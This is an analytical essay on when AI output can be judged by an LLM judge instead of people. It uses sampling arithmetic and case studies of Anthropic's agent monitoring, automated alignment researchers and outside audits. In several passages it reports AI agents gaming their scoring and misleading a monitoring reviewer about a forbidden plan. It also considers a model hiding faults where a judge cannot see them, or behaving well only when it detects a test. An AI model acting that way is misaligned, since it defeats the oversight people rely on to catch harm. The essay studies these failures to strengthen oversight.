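A judge with a good overall record can still do badly on the cases that matter. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 faults are in ordinary sessions and 100 are in very long ones, where several agents work together. If the judge catches 770 of the 900 and 30 of the 100, it has caught 80% overall but only 30% in the long sessions. The Overseer could reasonably hand over the ordinary sessions and keep the long ones for people. She needs a separate record for each kind of session to see this difference.

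Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) would ask for more than a record. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, they argue that relying on a particular output is warranted only if the system also communicates the limits of its competence, lets its users inspect and contest the output, and treats them as people whose own knowledge counts. A judge could meet the first condition by marking the verdicts it is unsure of. If it marked 3,000 passes as unsure, and half of its 200 misses were among them, a person could find about 95 more faults by spending 500 hours checking those passes. But a pass gives people nothing specific to contest, so an Overseer who had to be able to contest every output could hardly delegate anything. Karnatak and colleagues intend their framework for high-stakes work and say it applies less to outputs that serve as minor signals, which makes this requirement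 more reasonable.

Independence matters because a judge tends to pass the mistakes it shares with the model. Independence between judges also lets the Overseer use a second judge to estimate how many faults the first one missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish, releasing them and checking what share of the next catch is marked. Suppose the first judge finds 800 real faults, the second finds 700, and 560 are on both lists. The second judge found 70% of the first judge's faults, so if the two judges' misses are unrelated, it probably found about 70% of all faults. That gives an estimated total of 1,000. The judges found 940 between them, so both missed an estimated 60.

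Suppose the judges tend to miss the same faults, so that 660 are on both lists. The same calculation gives a total of about 848, and the Overseer would conclude that only eight faults escaped both judges, when 160 actually did. The more blind spots the judges share, the lower and more reassuring this estimate of missed faults becomes.

### What a missed fault costs

The judge misses 200 faults. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm they do and how much it would cost to find them. People would need about 16,400 hours to read the 98,210 transcripts the judge didn't flag, at ten minutes each. At $50 an hour, that would cost about $820,000 and uncover about 190 of the 200 faults. The extra reading would pay for itself only if the average missed fault cost more than about $4,300.

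Paying a person to read the model's work isn't worthwhile if the faults are untidy reports that a customer has to send back. If one of them is an agent deleting a hospital's records, the reading would be cheap compared with the harm, although money is a poor measure of harm to people who never agreed to the risk. An Overseer can also make handing over assessment justified without improving the judge, for example by releasing the model without permission to delete files, so that a missed fault of that kind does no damage.

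### Looking for misses

The simplest way to look for misses is to have people read some of the transcripts that the judge passed. Suppose they read 300, chosen at random, and find no fault. If more than about 1% of the unflagged transcripts were faulty, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them more than 95% of the time, so the Overseer can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 1%. But 1% of 98,210 is nearly 1,000 transcripts, so the judge could have missed more faults than the 800 it caught.

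In the example, where the judge missed 200 faulty transcripts, a sample of 300 would contain none of them 54% of the time. A clean sample is the most likely result even with a judge that misses a fifth of all faults. To bring the upper limit down to about 100 faulty transcripts, people would have to read 3,000 without finding a fault, which would take one person three months. To bring it down to ten, they would have to read about 25,000.

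These figures hold only if the readers never miss a fault. If they miss half, the upper limit on the fault rate from 300 clean readings rises from 1% to 2%. If they can't recognise the fault, even a very large sample gives no assurance.

Planting known faults takes less work than reading 300 random transcripts and gives a much more precise estimate of how many faults the judge missed. Suppose the Overseer mixes in 60 transcripts that people have already confirmed are faulty, and the judge catches 48. Its catch rate is probably between 68% and 88%, so if it found 800 real faults, it probably missed between about 110 and 380. This estimate holds only if the planted faults are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Random reading doesn't depend on that assumption and can turn up kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant, so an Overseer has good reason to use both.

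### People who could take over

If the judge turns out to be bad, people can't do its whole job themselves, because a team of ten would need about ten months to read the 100,000 transcripts. Taking over therefore has to mean that people can label a new set of test cases, work out what went wrong and choose a replacement, and that somebody has the authority to delay or restrict the release while they do it. A company that has people to read transcripts but a fixed release date doesn't meet this condition.

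How much unaided reading this requires depends on how else the company could get correct verdicts. If the judge only checks whether programs run, engineers can run the programs, so nobody needs to practise predicting the result. Developers have no such test for whether an agent meant to deceive someone, so if the judge decides that, they need people who can read well. They should keep up unaided reading where human labels are the ground truth, where new models behave in unfamiliar ways, and where beginners haven't yet learned to read without help.

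Reading for practice and reading to audit the judge require different samples. Someone who reads 20 random transcripts a week, in a little over three hours, will see about ten faults in a year if 1% of transcripts are faulty, which is too few to learn from. If a quarter of her practice transcripts contain known faults, she will see five a week and can find out straight away which ones she missed. But this practice may lead her to expect faults everywhere, and she can't use those transcripts to estimate how common faults are, so the audit still needs a random sample.

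### Rare, severe and hidden faults

Even when faults are rare, a judge can be more likely to find them than a person reading unaided. If exactly one of the 100,000 transcripts contains a fault that ought to stop the release, a judge with an 80% catch rate will probably find it, whereas a person who reads 1,000 at random has a 1% chance of seeing it. But when faults are rare, the Overseer has less evidence that the judge can catch them. If only three such faults have come up and the judge caught all three, its true catch rate could still be as low as about 37%. Checking a random sample of 300 transcripts the judge passed would probably not reveal a miss either.

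Any remaining doubt matters more when the possible harm is severe. Suppose the Overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a catastrophic fault that would show up in one transcript. If the judge would catch it 80% of the time, a clean report lowers that chance to about 2%. That helps, but few people would board a plane with a 2% chance of crashing. The Overseer would still need some other protection, such as limits on what the model can do.

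A fault that the model deliberately hides is worse, because the judge's catch rate on other faults doesn't apply to it. A model that has learned what the judge checks for could lie only where the log contains no evidence against it. If that cuts the judge's catch rate to 10%, a clean report lowers the chance of a catastrophic fault only from 10% to about 9%.

The same thing can happen without any intention to deceive. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on having AI agents do safety research, argues that optimisation pressure concentrates agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The same problem arises with LLM judges. Suppose a developer retrains a model on the judge's flags until the kinds of fault behind all 800 catches have disappeared. Only the kinds behind the 200 misses remain, so the judge will pass every transcript, and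 its 80% catch rate, though accurate when measured, will no longer apply.

Having people read random transcripts is more reliable here, because a model can't predict which ones they will pick. A random sample of 300 transcripts would have a 45% chance of including at least one of the 200 remaining faults. But this helps only if the reader can recognise the fault. If the model behaves well throughout the test because it detects that it is being tested, none of the transcripts will contain the fault.

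### Anthropic's automation index and agent monitoring

In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

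Claude also produced the ratings. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its narrowest level. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

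The index most clearly meets the conditions that errors do limited harm and that people could take over. A wrong percentage wouldn't lead directly to the release of a dangerous model, although it could mislead a government that relies on it. The employees who supervised the tasks can also say how much they did themselves, which gives Anthropic an easy way to look for errors. The index is weakest on independence, because a Claude model that overrates Claude's contribution could affect both the investigation and the rating. More than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or higher, and "leads" is the next level up. If the grader had mistakenly rated one in ten "collaborates" tasks as "leads", the true share would be about 19% instead of 26%. An error of that size wouldn't account for the rise since February unless the grader's ratings had also become more generous over the same months. Anthropic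 would need people to rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings to establish the grader's record.

Anthropic has handed over much more in monitoring its own agents, where a missed problem could do real harm. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. That month it blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system reviews the agents' activity afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person.

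Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per 1,000, so the system must be reviewing between 50 and 100 million a week. No workforce could read that many, which makes the case for using AI very strong. But the 50 cases that people see come from the top of the system's own list, so they can reveal false alarms but not missed faults. If people also read 300 random unflagged transcripts a week and found no faults, about 500,000 to a million faulty ones could still go undetected. Reading 100,000, a week's work for more than 400 people, would lower that limit to between 1,500 and 3,000. For monitoring on this scale, Anthropic has to depend mainly on testing the system with planted faults and on blocking actions that would do serious damage.

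### Automated researchers and how Anthropic scored them

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner delegated both research and much of the checking to Claude. They set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them on small open models and building on one another's results.

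Success depended on several measurements. For each problem, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues converted each score into the share of the possible improvement that a method had achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 had closed half of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the score for uneven results. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 43%, compared with 63% under an ordinary average. If it failed to improve one of the benchmarks, it would score zero.

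The agents never saw the test questions. Chen and colleagues also held out one benchmark for each of the ten problems, and the agents' top method improved the model's score on every one. The chosen methods also did well in almost all comparisons in Petri audits, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. However, the 28 human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is inflated by luck because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

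Each method also had to pass a check that it hadn't made the model less capable. The check was weak, because a method failed only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on following instructions fell for all ten of the reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and every method passed. Any one of those falls could be chance, but all ten together probably aren't, because if the methods had made no difference and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. Checking each method separately can therefore miss a fault that someone could see by considering all the results together.

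Claude Opus 4.8 also monitored for cheating by agents running on the same model. It flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 is among the methods the study reports. The number of undetected cases is unknown. The monitor missed about ten if it catches 80% of cheating, and 39 if it catches half. If people read 300 random unflagged runs and found no cheating, they could be fairly confident that at most about 14 cases remained. This assumes they could recognise cheating in the records, which were so long that the monitor had to read them in pieces.

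The main experiments come closer to meeting the conditions than the agent monitoring does. Many of the benchmarks have fixed answers, so their scores don't depend on Claude's opinion, and researchers inspected about 25 examples and 25 responses from each benchmark before using it. Researchers can use the held-back benchmarks to find methods that only appear to work. A mistake would do little harm because nobody was going to release the small models. Each method came with a written description, and the experienced researchers who supplied the human ideas could also examine the methods. The checks are only partly independent, because Claude models did the research, the monitoring and the audits.

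Handing over assessment is harder to justify in a further experiment, where Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to raise its score on Petri audits. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best result was 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. If a company used this method on a model it meant to sell, a problem the audit missed could do far more harm, and a flaw in the audit would affect both the training and the evidence that the training had worked. An earlier automated researcher at Anthropic had exploited its scoring in ways its designers didn't expect.

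### Outside assessors and independent audits

Anthropic has also let outsiders check its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and staff interviews. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the main finding, that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

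These checks led to disagreement with the company, which is some evidence that the checks were real. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report's staff survey was weak evidence. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

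The public can't check METR's work in the same way. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check but argued that publishing the details could help other companies speed up too. He may be right, but the removals leave readers in the position of Hardwig's B, with reasons to trust METR but little of the evidence.

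Independent audits, which Illinois's SB 315 deals with, could help an Overseer meet two of the conditions by giving her a way to find misses and a group of skilled people outside the company. They can't make a catastrophic miss tolerable. Auditors can discover what the company's judge misses if they choose which transcripts to read and label them themselves, but they add no independent evidence if they adopt the judge's verdicts. An audit requirement therefore needs to make auditors independent of that judge as well as of the company's management.

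Evaluators' access matters as much as their independence. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, and Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they will have access comparable to that of employees. With such access, an evaluator could randomly sample transcripts that the company hasn't selected.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

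Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls "automation bias".

The article mostly helps meet the condition that people can take over, though its requirement that they understand a system's limits also bears on the system's record. It sets no level of tolerable harm and doesn't require anyone to read a random sample of the outputs the system passed. Awareness alone may not prevent automation bias, since even payment and immediate feedback only partly reduced it in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces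 or other bodily features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which comes close to requiring independent human verdicts.

However, Article 14 would seldom apply to the judge in the example. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, decide who gets credit or help the police assess evidence. A judge that an AI company uses to test its own model before release isn't normally high-risk, and the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market. An AI company could adopt the article's requirements voluntarily, but it would have to add its own checks for shared errors and missed faults.

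### Whether people can keep pace

Supporters of delegation point out that human checking already slows the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule about how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If a program takes eight hours to write and two to review, even instantaneous writing would make the whole job only five times as fast. Automated researchers also cost much less than human ones. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each automated researcher and $150 an hour for each human.

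Even people who find the time to read may misunderstand what they read. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases of automated safety research at Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, written in dense jargon, and researchers who looked through them often got wrong impressions. Requiring a person to read everything could therefore add months of delay and still leave serious mistakes in place.

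The opposing view is that people who approve work they haven't checked, using a judge they haven't checked either, aren't overseeing anything. The Arcadia Impact cases also support this view, because the models sometimes cheated brazenly and the researchers found it hard to predict when. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* adds that agents may make mistakes unlike human ones and offer arguments that people can't evaluate. It also warns that people can draw an overconfident conclusion from correct results. Suppose five safety tests would each miss a danger 10% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, all five would miss it once in 100,000 cases. But if all five depend on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and they all fail when it is, the chance that they all miss the danger is at least 5%. The paper acknowledges that human research also contains undetected errors,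 so keeping AI out of the work wouldn't remove the problem.

A compromise is to delegate first where results are easy to check. *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using automated researchers for experimental work, including work on better ways to evaluate AI output, before relying on them for harder questions. This is sensible as long as people understand the tests applied to the improved methods and the automated researchers aren't secretly pursuing other goals, a possibility the essay discusses separately. Nobody yet has good data on how well oversight is keeping up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track this and the extent of automation, because existing benchmarks mostly measure what AI systems can do.

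The arithmetic of sampling supports handing over assessment for minor faults but not for dangerous ones. Finding no faults in a sample of 300 transcripts that a judge passed shows that fewer than about 1% of its passes are faulty, whether it passed 100,000 or 100 million. If an Overseer only needs to keep the rate of minor faults low, a few skilled readers can therefore keep pace with any amount of AI output, and she can hand over the rest. If she needs to know that no more than ten transcripts contain a dangerous action, people have to read about a quarter of all the transcripts, so human checking falls further behind as output grows. For dangerous faults, a judge's favourable report isn't enough to justify a release, and she should restrict what the model can do until a missed fault would be tolerable.
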